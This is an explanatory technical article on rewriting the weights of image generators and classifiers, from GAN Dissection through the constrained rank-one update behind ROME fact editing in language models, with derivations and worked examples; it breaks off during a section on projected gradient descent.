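# Rewriting rules inside image generators and classifiers, and how it led to fact editing in language models

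## Image networks and the first attempts to edit them

Model rewriting changes what a trained neural network does by altering a small, deliberately chosen part of its internal numbers instead of training it further on many new examples. David Bau and colleagues at MIT and Adobe Research introduced it in 2020 for networks that generate images. Within two years, researchers had applied the same mathematics to networks that classify images and then to language models, where they used it to change single facts, such as the city in which a landmark stands.

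*Rewriting a Deep Generative Model* (Bau, Liu and colleagues, 2020) describes an early edit to a network that had learned to draw horses from two million photographs. A user selected a helmet on a rider in one generated picture, pasted it onto a horse's head in another, and marked four more horse heads to show where the change should apply. The software altered the weights of one layer, which takes about eight seconds on a single graphics card. Afterwards the network drew hats on horses of different shapes, in different poses and settings. No photograph in the training data showed a horse in a hat, and the original network never drew one. The paper prints twelve before-and-after pairs, chosen from 1,000 random outputs because they best matched the user's selection, so they show the edit on the images where it had the most to change. The researchers measured how often such edits work on images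 of churches and faces, not horses.

### The parts of an image network

A neural network is a chain of layers. Each layer receives an array of numbers, multiplies them by its own stored numbers (the weights), adds up the products, applies a simple nonlinear function and passes the result on. Training sets the weights, which stay fixed afterwards. The numbers passed between layers, called activations, change with each input. StyleGAN2, the design behind the horse network, has 14 convolutional layers and 30 million adjustable parameters, most of them weights.

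In an image network, the activations between two layers form a feature map, a grid of locations that corresponds roughly to a coarse version of the picture. Each location holds a list of numbers, one per channel, called its feature vector. If the map has 512 channels, each feature vector has 512 numbers. One channel across the whole grid is called a unit.

A convolution turns one feature map into the next. It takes a small window of locations, commonly 3 × 3, multiplies the activations inside by a set of weights called a kernel, and sums the products into one number. Then the window moves along and the same weights do the same work at the next location. For output channel j at location p:

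y_j(p) = Σ_q Σ_i w(j, i, q) · x_i(p + q)

Here x_i is input channel i, q runs over the nine positions in the window, and w(j, i, q) is a weight. A layer that turns 512 channels into 256 has 256 × 512 × 3 × 3 weights, about 1.2 million, regardless of the grid's size. Since the weights do not depend on the position p, a unit that responds to a tree on the left of a picture also responds to a tree on the right.

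A generative adversarial network, or GAN, consists of two networks trained against each other. The generator turns a random vector, typically 512 numbers, into an image. The discriminator learns to tell generated images from real photographs, while the generator's weights are adjusted to make that harder. After training, only the generator is needed, and this is the network researchers edit. The GANs discussed here take no text or labels as input, so users can get a new church or horse by supplying a new random vector, but they can't describe the one they want in words.

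A classifier takes an image and assigns it to one of a fixed set of classes, such as "baseball field" or "kitchen". Bau's doctoral thesis, *Dissection of Deep Neural Networks* (2021), describes a unit in a classifier of places that responds strongly to people in hats, across many kinds of hat and pose. Removing that unit made the classifier worse at recognising baseball fields and construction sites. It may no longer have been able to detect caps and helmets, but this is hard to check because a classifier outputs only a label. Bau moved from classifiers to generators because a generator outputs a picture, in which anyone can see what has gone missing.

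The usual way to change either kind of network is fine-tuning. Training measures the network's error on examples and shifts each weight slightly to reduce it, many times over. Fine-tuning continues this process on new examples, starting from weights that are already good, and adjusts either all layers (global fine-tuning) or one (local). It takes much less computation than training from scratch because, as the University of Virginia's *Transfer Learning* explains, the network already has useful features to build on. Fine-tuning is less suited to a small, specific change, such as putting hats on horses. Photographs of horses in hats are hard to find, and a person could make only a handful by hand. Bau and colleagues argued that a generator with 30 million weights quickly learns to reproduce those few images, but the change doesn't carry over to others.

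### Editing an image, an activation or a weight

A person can change a generated picture by editing the image itself, the network's activations or its weights, and these methods differ in how widely the change applies.

Image editing alters the pixels of one picture. The network plays no part in it, and the next picture comes out as before.

To edit activations, software pauses one run of the network at some layer, overwrites a few numbers in the feature map, and lets the remaining layers finish the computation. Because these layers generate the altered picture, an added object tends to blend in with its surroundings. The edit does not change the weights, so running the network again on the same random vector without the edit produces the original picture.

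Editing a network's weights changes the computation in every later run. In the blog post *Rewriting a Deep Generative Model*, which shares its title with the paper, Bau (2020) compared the earlier work on activations to changing the fields of one database record, and the new work to changing the logic of the program. In his thesis, he describes activations as carrying the data and weights as carrying the rules for processing it. A rule here is a regular dependence that the network learns in training, such as "towers end in pointed tops", and that people infer from what the network does.

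### GAN Dissection

The evidence that generators contain such rules came from work on activations. In *GAN Dissection*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2018) studied several versions of Progressive GAN, an older generator design than StyleGAN2. Each version was trained to draw one type of scene, such as churches, kitchens or conference rooms. They asked whether a generator has internal variables for the objects a person sees in its pictures, and whether those variables cause the objects to appear.

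They began by matching units to objects. For each unit they took its feature map, enlarged it to the size of the generated image, and marked the pixels where the unit's activation exceeded a threshold. A separate, already trained segmentation network labelled each pixel of the same image as tree, door, sofa or one of several hundred other categories. The score for a unit and an object class is the intersection over union:

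IoU = |A ∩ S| / |A ∪ S|

where A is the set of pixels that the unit marks and S the set that the segmentation network assigns to the class, both counted over many images. A score of 1 would be a perfect match. The researchers then labelled each unit with the class on which it scored highest.

Even the best units matched their objects only loosely. One unit in a dining-room generator matched tables of different colours, materials and angles with an IoU of 0.34, and the researchers accepted an IoU as low as 0.05 if pixel accuracy was high enough. The labels still mostly agreed with human judgment. People looking at 512 units of a living-room generator agreed on a word for 201 of them. The automatic method gave a confident label to 154 of those, and raters accepted 149 of these labels. Units that matched whole objects and their parts clustered in the middle layers, 4 to 7 of 14. The first layer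 had almost none, and units from layer 10 onward mostly matched materials, edges and colours.

A unit can light up wherever there is a tree without having any part in drawing it. The second half of the method therefore forces units off and on. To switch a set of units off, the researchers set their activations to zero. To switch it on, they set the activations to a fixed high value, the average that those units take where the object is present. The later layers then finish the picture, and the segmentation network measures how much of the object it contains. The average causal effect of a set of units U on an object class c is

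δ(U → c) = E[s_c(x_on)] − E[s_c(x_off)]

where s_c measures the presence of class c in an image, x_on and x_off are the pictures with the units forced on and off, and E is the average over many images and locations.

Objects usually depend on several units at once, and 512 units have far too many subsets to try. So the researchers gave each unit a number between 0 and 1 that set how strongly the intervention applied to it. They adjusted these numbers by gradient descent to make the causal effect large, with a penalty that kept the numbers small, and then took the 20 highest-ranking units. The set is specific to an object class and a generator, but it is the same for every image.

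In a conference-room generator, switching off 20 of 512 units removed most of the people, curtains or windows, depending on which 20 were chosen. Tables and chairs shrank but seldom vanished. Windows were harder to remove from bedrooms, as hard as chairs were from conference rooms. The researchers hypothesized, but did not test, that an object is harder to remove when the training data leaves less choice about including it, since conference rooms always have chairs and bedrooms nearly always have a window. Successful removals were specific. When the tree units were switched off in a church generator, the buildings remained, and parts of them that trees had hidden became visible.

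The same approach also repaired faults. By looking through the images that most activated each unit, a person could find 20 units responsible for visual glitches in about ten minutes. Switching them off lowered the Fréchet Inception Distance, which measures how much generated images differ from real ones, from 43.16 to 27.14. Switching off 20 random units left it at 43.17. The test used images in which the faulty units were highly active, so the gain applies more to the generator's bad pictures than to its typical ones.

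### Doors on walls and doors in the sky

Switching units on produced the result that led toward rewriting. The researchers forced on 20 units that cause doors in a church generator, at a single location in layer 4. When that location was on a building, a door appeared, and its size, orientation, material and style matched the building. This worked best in plausible places, such as where there was already a window or brickwork. The same intervention produced no door in the sky or on a tree.

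The researchers followed the change through the rest of the network. A small disturbance at layer 4 grew as it passed through the later layers and peaked at layer 12. By the final feature layer, its effect was larger near buildings than near trees or sky. The later layers therefore respond to a door signal differently depending on its surroundings, and their weights determine how. Bau told MIT News, in *Rewriting the rules of machine-generated art*, that this was "like an 'if' statement in a program", and that he then searched the layers for where the condition was located. That search led to the view of a layer as a memory that pairs contexts with outputs.

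The door experiment showed that context matters, but not that the network stores the condition in a single entry that could be rewritten. The condition could have been spread over many layers, and the 2018 paper listed how the network suppresses the door signal as an open question. Even after the weight-editing method existed, Bau's (2020) conference slides, *Rewriting Generative Networks*, listed adding doors to the sky as a difficult case.

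### What switching units leaves unchanged

GANPaint, an application the group built on dissection, lets a person choose "door" or "dome" and scribble on a generated picture. Each stroke turns on 20 of the generator's units in the scribbled area. An edit changes only that picture, and the way the generator responds to context limits what the person can paint.

Image generators seldom let a user ask for a bedroom with its lamps off. In *Local Relighting of Real Scenes* (2022), Cui, Jahanian and colleagues, including Bau, later looked for a lamp control inside a StyleGAN2 network that generates bedrooms. They generated 12 bedrooms, chose one in which a lamp lit a wall, and marked the lit patch by hand. They then set each of the network's 5,120 control channels to zero in turn and measured how much the patch changed. The channel with the largest effect also controlled lamp lighting in other generated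 bedrooms, so one annotated image was enough to find it.

Turning the channel up brightened lamps realistically, but turning it down often left an unnatural dark patch over the lamp. A second network trained on these darkened pictures left some of the reflected light on the ceiling. In talks, Bau has described the same flaw, in which the lamps go out but the glow on the wall remains, and has said that about twenty other units control subtler lighting effects of that kind. Changing the channel also affected every lamp in a room unless the researchers restricted the change to one region of the feature map. They got lamps to turn off cleanly by training the second network to turn brightened pictures back into normal ones.

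These interventions leave the bedroom generator unchanged. Someone has to set the channel again for each picture, or the generator draws lit lamps as before. Zeroing a unit in every run, as with the faulty units above, makes an override permanent, but it only deletes the channel wherever it occurs. It cannot make the generator produce something new in a familiar context, such as trees on top of towers or hats on horses' heads. Zeroing can also leave traces of what it is meant to remove. When Bau and colleagues zeroed 30 units to remove watermarks from a church generator, some of the text remained. Changing the rule itself requires changing the weights, and attempts to do so followed in quick succession.

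- **2019:** Bau and colleagues present *GAN Dissection*, first posted in November 2018, at the machine-learning conference ICLR.
- **2020:** Bau and colleagues publish generator rewriting, and suggest in their closing remarks that rewriting will become attractive for other models such as GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of that year.
- **2021:** A group at MIT applies the same weight change to image classifiers.
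- **2022:** Kevin Meng, Bau and colleagues publish Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), which writes a single fact into one layer of a GPT language model.

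## A layer read as a memory of keys and values

To look for the condition behind the door experiment, Bau and colleagues used a model of memory from the early 1970s, in which one matrix (a rectangular table of numbers) stores many pairs of vectors. Each pair consists of a key and a value, and multiplying the matrix by a key returns its value. If a layer works this way, the key comes from a place in the picture, such as the top of a tower, and the value is the shape to draw there. Changing a rule then means changing one pair.

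### Pairs stored as sums of products

Teuvo Kohonen, at Helsinki University of Technology, was interested in associative search, where a system finds a stored item from a related item or from a fragment of the item itself. Other researchers had modelled such memories on holograms, and one earlier design, Steinbuch's "Lernmatrix", used a matrix of switches. Kohonen (1972), in *Correlation Matrix Memories*, replaced the switches with sums of products. To store a pair, multiply every number in the value by every number in the key, and add the resulting table to the matrix:

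W = Σᵢ vᵢkᵢᵀ

Here vᵢkᵢᵀ is the table whose entry in row a and column b is the a-th number of the value times the b-th number of the key. If keys have N numbers and values have M, W has M rows and N columns. To recall a value, multiply W by a key:

Wkⱼ = Σᵢ vᵢ(kᵢᵀkⱼ)

The term kᵢᵀkⱼ is the inner product of two keys, found by multiplying their matching entries and adding the results. If every key has length 1 and all keys are orthogonal (at right angles to one another), the inner product of a key with itself is 1 and with any other key is 0. Only the term with i = j remains, so Wkⱼ equals vⱼ exactly.

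Two pairs are enough to see it. Let k₁ = (0.6, 0.8) go with v₁ = (2, 1), and k₂ = (0.8, −0.6) with v₂ = (0, 3). Both keys have length 1, and their inner product is 0.48 − 0.48 = 0. The sum of the two tables is

W = [1.2, 1.6; 3.0, −1.0]

with a semicolon between the rows. Multiplying W by k₁ gives (0.72 + 1.28, 1.8 − 0.8) = (2, 1), and multiplying it by k₂ gives (0.96 − 0.96, 2.4 + 0.6) = (0, 3). The 3.0 in the lower left corner is 0.6 from the first pair plus 2.4 from the second, so it belongs to neither. Searching a layer for the one weight that makes towers pointed would fail for the same reason, even if the layer did hold such a pair.

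James Anderson, at Rockefeller University, derived the same matrix that year from a model of the brain. In *A Simple Neural Network Generating an Interactive Memory* (Anderson, 1972), he described one group of neurons projecting to another and assumed that each connection changes in proportion to the product of the activity on its two sides. Presenting a stored pattern to the first group then produces its partner in the second, plus a calculable amount of noise from the other stored pairs. Kohonen worked out the properties of the matrix without considering brains.

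A stored pair survives damage to the matrix because it is spread over all the entries. Kohonen simulated a memory for patterns on a grid of 140 elements, with each pattern serving as both key and value. A complete matrix would have had 19,600 entries, but the simulation used 4,000 randomly connected ones. When the key was only part of a stored pattern, the memory returned the pattern with some gaps. Inexact keys work because the matrix is linear. Since W(k + e) = Wk + We, a small error in the key causes a small error in the value. An image network needs this tolerance because no two generated towers have identical feature vectors.

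### Keys that overlap

In practice, keys are seldom orthogonal. If the first pair stays the same but the second key becomes (1, 0), the inner product of the two keys is 0.6. The sum of products then returns (2, 2.8) for k₁, which is v₁ plus 0.6 times v₂. For the second key it returns (1.2, 3.6), which is v₂ plus 0.6 times v₁. Kohonen called this mixing of values crosstalk, and its size depends on the inner product of the keys.

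The crosstalk comes from how the matrix is built, and a different matrix avoids it. Kohonen and Ruohonen (1973), in *Representation of Associated Data by Matrix Operators*, showed that perfect recall is possible whenever the keys are linearly independent, meaning that no key is a weighted sum of the others. In the example, W = [0, 2.5; 3, −1] returns the values (2, 1) and (0, 3) exactly.

A third pair breaks this. In two dimensions any third key is a weighted sum of the first two, and the matrix has already settled its value: W returns (2.5, −1) for the key (0, 1). Someone who wants (0.5, −1) there has to accept errors. Kohonen and Ruohonen chose the matrix that makes the sum of squared errors as small as possible:

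W₀ = the W that minimizes Σᵢ ‖vᵢ − Wkᵢ‖²

Put the keys side by side as the columns of a matrix K, and the values as the columns of V. At the minimum the remaining errors, V − W₀K, must be orthogonal to the rows of K, which gives the normal equation

W₀KKᵀ = VKᵀ

Its solution is W₀ = VK⁺, where K⁺ is the pseudoinverse of K, a substitute for the inverse that exists for every matrix. When KKᵀ has an ordinary inverse, W₀ is VKᵀ(KKᵀ)⁻¹. KKᵀ is the second-moment matrix C. It has N rows and N columns however many keys there are, and records which directions the keys use most. For the three pairs of the example, the solution is W₀ = [0.48, 1.14; 3, −1], which recalls:

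| Key | Value wanted | Value recalled |
|---|---|---|
| (0.6, 0.8) | (2, 1) | (1.2, 1) |
| (1, 0) | (0, 3) | (0.48, 3) |
| (0, 1) | (0.5, −1) | (1.14, −1) |

The squared errors add up to 1.28. Keeping the old matrix would have fit the first two pairs exactly but left a squared error of 4 on the third. Least squares fits the new pair partly by adding error to the two old ones, so inserting one pair exactly requires a different calculation.

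Kohonen and Ruohonen also pointed out that this matrix is the one linear regression gives for predicting values from keys. The best memory of this kind therefore returns an output for every key, including keys that nobody stored.

### How many pairs fit

As in the example, a matrix whose keys have N numbers can recall at most N arbitrary pairs exactly, because at most N keys of that length can be linearly independent. Longer values don't raise the limit.

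That is the capacity when the output has to equal the value. Recent theory uses a looser standard, in which the output only has to match the right value better than any other value on a fixed list. In *Sharp Capacity Thresholds in Linear Associative Memory*, Barnfield, Kim and colleagues (2026) found the capacity under this standard for random keys and values of length d. As d grows, some d × d matrix retrieves all n pairs if d² is more than 2n log n, and no matrix does if d² is less. For d = 512, the formula gives nearly 14,000 pairs, about 27 times the limit for exact output. The logarithm appears because each right value has to score higher than all n − 1 wrong ones, and the highest of many random scores grows slowly with their number.

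Kohonen's plain sum of products does less well. Barnfield and colleagues proved that it succeeds once d² exceeds 8n log n. Giorlandino, Goldt and Maillard (2026), in *Factual recall in linear associative memories*, reached the same threshold of 2 by studying a simplified problem where every key has its own list of competing values. They also explained that the plain sum does worse because its scores for right answers vary widely, and some fall below the score of the best wrong answer. The best matrix lifts the right scores to just above the level that the wrong ones reach.

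The looser standard suits a network that picks a word or a class from a list. An image generator's later layers turn whatever vector they receive into an image, so the error in the value itself matters, and least squares measures that error.

### A convolution as a table of patches

Bau and colleagues regrouped the multiplications in a convolution's sliding window so that the layer could be read as a lookup by key. In a layer with 256 × 512 × 3 × 3 weights, only the 512 dimension corresponds to input channels. Combining the other three gives a matrix with 256 × 3 × 3 = 2,304 rows and 512 columns.

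The key is now the feature vector at one input location, with 512 numbers. Multiplying the matrix by it gives 2,304 numbers, which fill a 3 × 3 patch with 256 channels. The layer does this at every input location and adds the patches where they overlap. The output is identical to that of the usual description, in which each output location gathers contributions from nine input locations, because both descriptions add the same products of weights and activations at each output location.

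The matrix covers only the linear step of the layer. StyleGAN2 also rescales the channels for each image and applies a bias and a nonlinear function, so the method needs adjusting to work on a real layer.

A layer of this size could store up to 512 arbitrary key-value pairs exactly. A single image exceeds that limit, because one 32 × 32 feature map has 1,024 locations, each with a key. The least-squares version of the memory is therefore the relevant one.

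### What the algebra leaves open

Any convolution can be regrouped in this way, even an untrained one with random weights, so the regrouping is not evidence that the network stores rules.

In the conference slides, Bau adds the assumption that if a layer's function is to recall values with minimal error, its weights satisfy the least-squares equation. Nobody can check this against the layer's intended values, because training evaluates only the finished picture and sets no targets for the layers inside. But the editing method doesn't need such targets. If V is the layer's current output, V = W₀K, then W₀KKᵀ = VKᵀ holds for any weights, and preserving the old pairs means preserving the layer's current behaviour. Bau and colleagues state their goal for a layer as the smallest average change from its current outputs.

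In his thesis, Bau hypothesizes that a layer works like a lookup table, with an entry that maps "top of a tower" to "draw a pointy rooftop". This claim about meaning needs evidence that similar places in different pictures produce similar keys, and that a value draws something recognisable without help from its neighbours. If a rooftop depended on the joint pattern of nine neighbouring keys, changing one key-value pair would not change the rule for rooftops.

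Bau and colleagues looked at both conditions in a StyleGAN2 network trained on churches. They took the feature vector at one location and searched other generated images for locations with closely matching vectors. The matches fell on similar parts of different buildings. To see a value, they kept the features at one location, set all others to zero, and ran the remaining layers, which produced a small piece of architecture. They report that a patch of features rendered alone usually gives the same object as it does in the full picture. This holds better in some layers than in others, and they used the difference to decide which layers to edit. The published pictures are only examples, so they don't show how often a randomly chosen key would match places that a person could name.

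Other groups found related structure without looking for a memory. *Editing in Style* (Collins, Bala and colleagues, 2020) clustered the feature vectors of StyleGAN generators by direction, without using labels. The clusters covered the eyes, nose and mouth in a face generator, and the bed, pillows and windows in a bedroom generator. Clustering algorithms always return clusters, so the finding is that these matched whole objects and parts. The match appeared only at certain layers, and the researchers chose the layer and the number of clusters by looking at the results. The first layer with a 32 × 32 grid worked best for their generators.

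*Segmentation in Style* (2021) describes the same kind of clustering in StyleGAN2, using vectors of 512 numbers on a 64 × 64 grid. When the researchers generated new images and assigned each location to the nearest existing cluster, the clusters marked the same kinds of region as before. This is close to what a memory requires, since a key from one image has to work in others. Clusters from earlier layers were coarser and corresponded better to objects, while those from later layers were finer and less meaningful.

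A matrix responds to directions in its input, so a layer can tell tower tops from treetops most easily if the two kinds of key lie in different directions. Xu and Zheng (2021) tested whether they do in *Linear Semantics in Generative Adversarial Networks*. They trained a single linear map to predict the object at each pixel from a generator's feature vectors, using 51,200 generated images labelled by a segmentation network. They then compared it with two nonlinear models on 10,000 new images, scoring each by its overlap with the segmentation network's labels (the IoU measure from *GAN Dissection*, averaged over classes). For StyleGAN2, the linear map scored 79.7% on faces, 53.9% on bedrooms and 37.7% on churches, compared with 81.0%, 55.8% and 38.7% for the better nonlinear model. With only 16 labelled images, the linear map reached 88% of its full score on faces and 74% on churches.

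The comparison supports the idea that object classes lie along directions, but only as far as these features reveal the classes, and on churches the overlap was low for every model. Xu and Zheng also stacked the features of all layers at each pixel, so their vectors carried more information than a single layer's key. Predicting "tower" from a feature vector with a linear map also doesn't prove that this information causes the next layer to draw a spire. Testing that requires changing what the layer returns for the key and checking whether the spires change.

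Viewing the layer as a memory also explains why switching units off was so imprecise. A unit is one of the 512 numbers in every key, so switching it off affects many keys. The key for a tower top is a combination of all 512 numbers, and the matrix can treat that combination differently from others that use the same units. Geva and colleagues later described language models as memories in a different way, in which each neuron of a feed-forward layer holds its own key and value.

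## The constrained rank-one update, step by step

The least-squares memory spreads its errors over all the pairs it stores. Rewriting a rule needs a stricter result, in which one new pair comes out exactly and the others change as little as possible. Bau and colleagues departed from Kohonen and Ruohonen at this point. They wrote k* for the key to overwrite and v* for its new value, and looked for the matrix W₁ that solves this problem:

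minimize ‖V − WK‖² subject to Wk* = v*

As before, K and V hold the stored keys and values. In the editing software, users supply k* and v* by selecting parts of generated images.

### Deriving the update

At the smallest possible error, no small change to W reduces the error further. With the condition Wk* = v*, this has to hold only for changes that leave Wk* alone. The standard tool for such problems is a Lagrange multiplier, an extra unknown that enforces the condition. Here it is a vector Λ with one number per output:

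L(W, Λ) = ½‖V − WK‖² − Λᵀ(Wk* − v*)

Setting the derivative with respect to W to zero gives

W₁KKᵀ = VKᵀ + Λk*ᵀ

The original matrix satisfies the normal equation W₀KKᵀ = VKᵀ. Subtracting it from the line above cancels VKᵀ, so the stored values drop out of the problem. With C = KKᵀ, what remains is

(W₁ − W₀)C = Λk*ᵀ

Multiplying by C⁻¹ on the right, and using the fact that C is symmetric, gives the update:

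W₁ = W₀ + Λ(C⁻¹k*)ᵀ

To find Λ, put this W₁ into the condition W₁k* = v*. The result is W₀k* + Λ(k*ᵀC⁻¹k*) = v*, and since the term in brackets is a single number,

Λ = (v* − W₀k*) / (k*ᵀC⁻¹k*)

The numerator is the gap between the output a user wants and the layer's current output. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) could use this formula directly in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* because the part of the language model they edited is a plain matrix.

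The vector C⁻¹k* is the update direction d. Every row of the weight change is a multiple of d, so the change is a rank-one matrix. The direction depends on the key and on C. The new value affects only Λ, which determines how far each row moves. In his slides, Bau summed this up as "The update direction d is the rule", with the copied and pasted example as the goal. C is the same for every edit, so it needs computing only once.

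### A worked example

Take a layer with two input channels and one output. It stores two pairs, (2, 0) → 2 and (0, 1) → 3. The matrix W₀ = (1, 3) recalls both exactly, and

C = [4, 0; 0, 1]

because the first key contributes 2² = 4 in the first direction and the second key contributes 1 in the second. For the key (1, 1) the layer returns 1 + 3 = 4. Suppose a user wants 5.

The update direction is d = C⁻¹k* = (0.25, 1). The denominator k*ᵀC⁻¹k* is 0.25 + 1 = 1.25, so Λ = 1/1.25 = 0.8. The weights change by 0.8 × (0.25, 1) = (0.2, 0.8), so W₁ = (1.2, 3.8).

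A simpler method would move the weights along the key itself, which is the direction a step of ordinary gradient descent takes. Adding (0.5, 0.5) also produces 5, but the stored pairs change more:

| Weights | Output for (2, 0) | Output for (0, 1) | Output for (1, 1) | Squared change to stored outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original (1, 3) | 2 | 3 | 4 | 0 |
| Constrained update (1.2, 3.8) | 2.4 | 3.8 | 5 | 0.16 + 0.64 = 0.80 |
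| Along k* (1.5, 3.5) | 3.0 | 3.5 | 5 | 1.00 + 0.25 = 1.25 |

The constrained update puts most of the change into the second weight, because the stored keys use the first direction more heavily. If the target were 7 instead of 5, d would stay the same and Λ would triple to 2.4, giving weights of (1.6, 5.4).

### Disturbing the present outputs as little as possible

Since the normal equation holds for any weights when V is the layer's current output, the same update solves a problem that makes no reference to training. Write ΔW for the change to the weights, and ask for the smallest disturbance to what the layer does now:

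minimize Σᵢ ‖ΔW kᵢ‖² subject to ΔW k* = v* − W₀k*

*A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (Gupta, Sajnani and Anumanchipalli, 2024) states the editing problem in this form from the start. *CoRect* (2026) replaces the sum with an average over ordinary keys, so that C = E[kkᵀ]. The edit stays the same, because dividing C by the number of keys scales d up and Λ down by the same factor.

Kwon, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Moir*, give a short proof that needs no Lagrange multiplier. The total disturbance equals tr(ΔW C ΔWᵀ), where tr adds up the diagonal entries of a matrix. Let ΔW* = Λdᵀ be the constrained update, and let ΔW* + E be any other change that satisfies the condition. Both give the same output for k*, so Ek* = 0. The disturbance of the other change is

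tr(ΔW* C ΔW*ᵀ) + 2 tr(ΔW* C Eᵀ) + tr(E C Eᵀ)

Since ΔW*C = Λk*ᵀ, the middle term is 2Λᵀ(Ek*), which is zero. The last term is never negative, and if C is invertible, it is zero only when E is zero. So every alternative disturbs the layer more than the constrained update. In the example, the move along k* differs from the constrained update by E = (0.3, −0.3). This adds 4 × 0.09 + 0.09 = 0.45 to the disturbance, raising it from 0.80 to 1.25.

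The proof also covers image networks in which an error in one output channel may spoil the picture more than the same error in another. Kwon and colleagues weight the output errors by a matrix G and find the same solution for every G, because the condition already fixes the output for k*.

### What an edit costs

For a layer with one output, putting ΔW = Λdᵀ into the disturbance gives Λ²(k*ᵀC⁻¹k*), and substituting the formula for Λ gives the cost of the edit:

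cost = (v* − W₀k*)² / (k*ᵀC⁻¹k*)

With several outputs, the numerator becomes the squared length of v* − W₀k*. In the example, the fraction is 1/1.25 = 0.8, as in the table.

The denominator measures how unusual the key is. In the example, the key (1, 0) lies in the heavily used direction, and its denominator is 0.25. Raising its output by 1 moves the output of the stored key (2, 0) by 2, because that key points the same way and is twice as long. The total squared change in the stored keys' outputs is therefore 4. For the key (0, 1), the denominator is 1, and the same edit gives a total of 1. If the stored keys rarely pointed in the second direction, so that C had 0.01 there instead of 1, the denominator would be 100 and the total would be 0.01. An edit changes the stored keys' outputs less when its key lies in a direction where the stored keys rarely point.

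For a real layer, it helps to take C as an average over ordinary keys. The edit's side effects are then measured by the average squared change in output per key, and the average score of a key equals N, the number of channels. In a layer with 512 input channels, editing a key with the average score produces a mean squared change that is 1/512 of the squared change requested, or about 4% of the requested change in a typical output. The average is low because the outputs for most keys hardly change, but those for keys close to k* change almost as much as the output for k*.

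If no stored key has a component in some direction, C has no inverse and the formula fails. Gupta and colleagues note that C is invertible once the sample contains N linearly independent keys (6,400 for the language model GPT-2 XL), and that editors sample far more than that. A harder problem is that C measures only how rare a direction is in the sample. Kwon and colleagues found that when C came from Wikipedia text, editing damaged a language model's arithmetic and coding much more than its general knowledge, because such text seldom uses the directions those skills depend on. Users of an image generator can avoid some of this problem by collecting keys from the pictures it generates.

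### What happens to other keys

The update moves the output for any other key k by

ΔW k = (dᵀk / dᵀk*) (v* − W₀k*)

The update moves every output in the same direction as the edited one, scaled by a single number that depends on the key k. *Knowledge in Superposition* (Hu, Cao and colleagues, 2024) shows that this number is the inner product of k* and k after both are multiplied by C^(−1/2), divided by the squared length of the transformed k*. This transformation, called whitening, rescales the space so that ordinary keys spread equally in all directions.

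In the example, the number is 0.4 for (2, 0) and 0.8 for (0, 1), which are the changes in the table. It is zero for (4, −1), so the output stays at 1. A key close to the edited one, such as (1.1, 0.9), gets 0.94 of the change. This number determines both how much an edit spreads to similar cases and how much it leaks into unrelated ones, so a user can't increase one and reduce the other without choosing a different direction.

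The direction C⁻¹k* minimizes leakage, but it can weaken the edit's effect on similar cases. Suppose the tower in another picture gives the key (1, 0.8) instead of (1, 1), so that it differs in the rarely used direction. The constrained update applies 0.84 of the change to this key, while the update along k* applies 0.9. For the key (0.8, 1), which differs in the common direction, the constrained update applies 0.96 and the update along k* again applies 0.9. Multiplying by C⁻¹ makes the edit more sensitive to small differences in rare directions and less sensitive to differences in common ones.

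Liu, Si and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Covariance Trap*, measured this effect in a language model, using a batch form of the update to change several facts about one subject. When they rephrased an edited statement as a question or an instruction, the key barely changed (its cosine similarity to the original was about 0.9). But the layer's output moved by 26.1 on average, more than the random shifts of about 23.3 that the edited answer could survive. Replacing C with the identity matrix, which for a single key means moving along k* itself, cut the shift to 17.4. They conclude that C is redundant because the keys of different subjects are almost orthogonal anyway (a cosine similarity of 0.04 in one comparison). But that comparison covers only subjects, and C also protects everything else the layer processes, including the arithmetic and coding that Kwon and colleagues saw fail when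 C did not represent them well.

The denominator of Λ also needs care, because a small error in it can produce a huge update. Yang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Collapse of LLMs in Model Editing*, traced one such failure to the original ROME code. The code used two versions of the key in the denominator, one averaged over several contexts and one from the subject's name alone. The two were usually similar, but when the subject was the first word of the prompt, they differed so much that the denominator in GPT-2 XL averaged 0.04 instead of 9.60. A single edit could then raise the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts ordinary text, from about 69 to over 26,000. When the same version was used in both places, the highest perplexity after an edit was about 71.

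### Layers with biases, normalization and ReLU

The update so far covers only a layer's linear step. Write f(k; W) for the whole computation, including the bias, the rescaling of channels and a nonlinear function such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The condition f(k*; W) = v* has no general closed-form solution, so Bau and colleagues kept the direction d from the linear case and searched for Λ numerically:

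Λ₁ = the Λ that minimizes ‖v* − f(k*; W₀ + Λdᵀ)‖

For a layer with 512 input channels and values of 2,304 numbers, this leaves 2,304 numbers to adjust instead of about 1.2 million weights. They argue for keeping d because the update restricts the rows of W, which act on the layer's input, while the nonlinear steps act on its output.

The optimality proof no longer holds after this step. With a bias of −2.5 and a ReLU added to the worked example, the stored key (2, 0) gives 2 − 2.5, which the ReLU turns into 0, and (0, 1) gives 0.5. The key (1, 1) gives 1.5, and the user wants 2.5. The constrained update still produces 2.5 and leaves the output for (2, 0) at 0, but it changes the output for (0, 1) by 0.8, for a total squared change of 0.64. Moving along k* changes both stored outputs by 0.5, for a smaller total of 0.50. The best weights are (1.4, 3.6), with a total of 0.45. Because the ReLU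 removes small increases for (2, 0), a change in the heavily used direction affects the stored outputs less than C indicates.

*CrispEdit* (Ikram, Firouzkouhi and colleagues, 2026), a more recent method for editing language models, preserves the network's loss on reference data instead of a layer's outputs. For small weight changes, it approximates the increase in loss by a quadratic form whose matrix describes how sharply the loss curves in each direction, and it restricts edits to directions of low curvature. It measures change in a way that has no first-order term at the original weights, so the approximation doesn't require training to have reached a minimum. *CrispEdit* also proves that any change to a layer that keeps all its outputs on the reference data the same lies in a direction of zero curvature. The reverse isn't true, so preserving a layer's outputs is stricter than necessary.

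The full curvature is often too large to fit in a computer's memory, so a common approximation, K-FAC, treats the curvature of a layer as a product of two smaller matrices. One is C, computed from the layer's inputs, and the other measures how sensitive the loss is to each output. Kwon and colleagues observe that this gives the weighted problem in their proof, with the second matrix as G, so d is again the best direction. This makes d approximately right in a nonlinear network as long as the loss's sensitivity to the outputs doesn't depend much on the key. The ReLU example breaks this condition, because the output is insensitive to small changes for only one of the two stored keys.

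### Gradient steps with projection

Bau and colleagues usually reached the solution by another route, projected gradient descent. The software takes ordinary gradient steps on all the layer's weights to bring f(k*; W) closer to v*. It then projects the accumulated change back onto the allowed direction:

ΔW → ΔW ddᵀ / (dᵀd)

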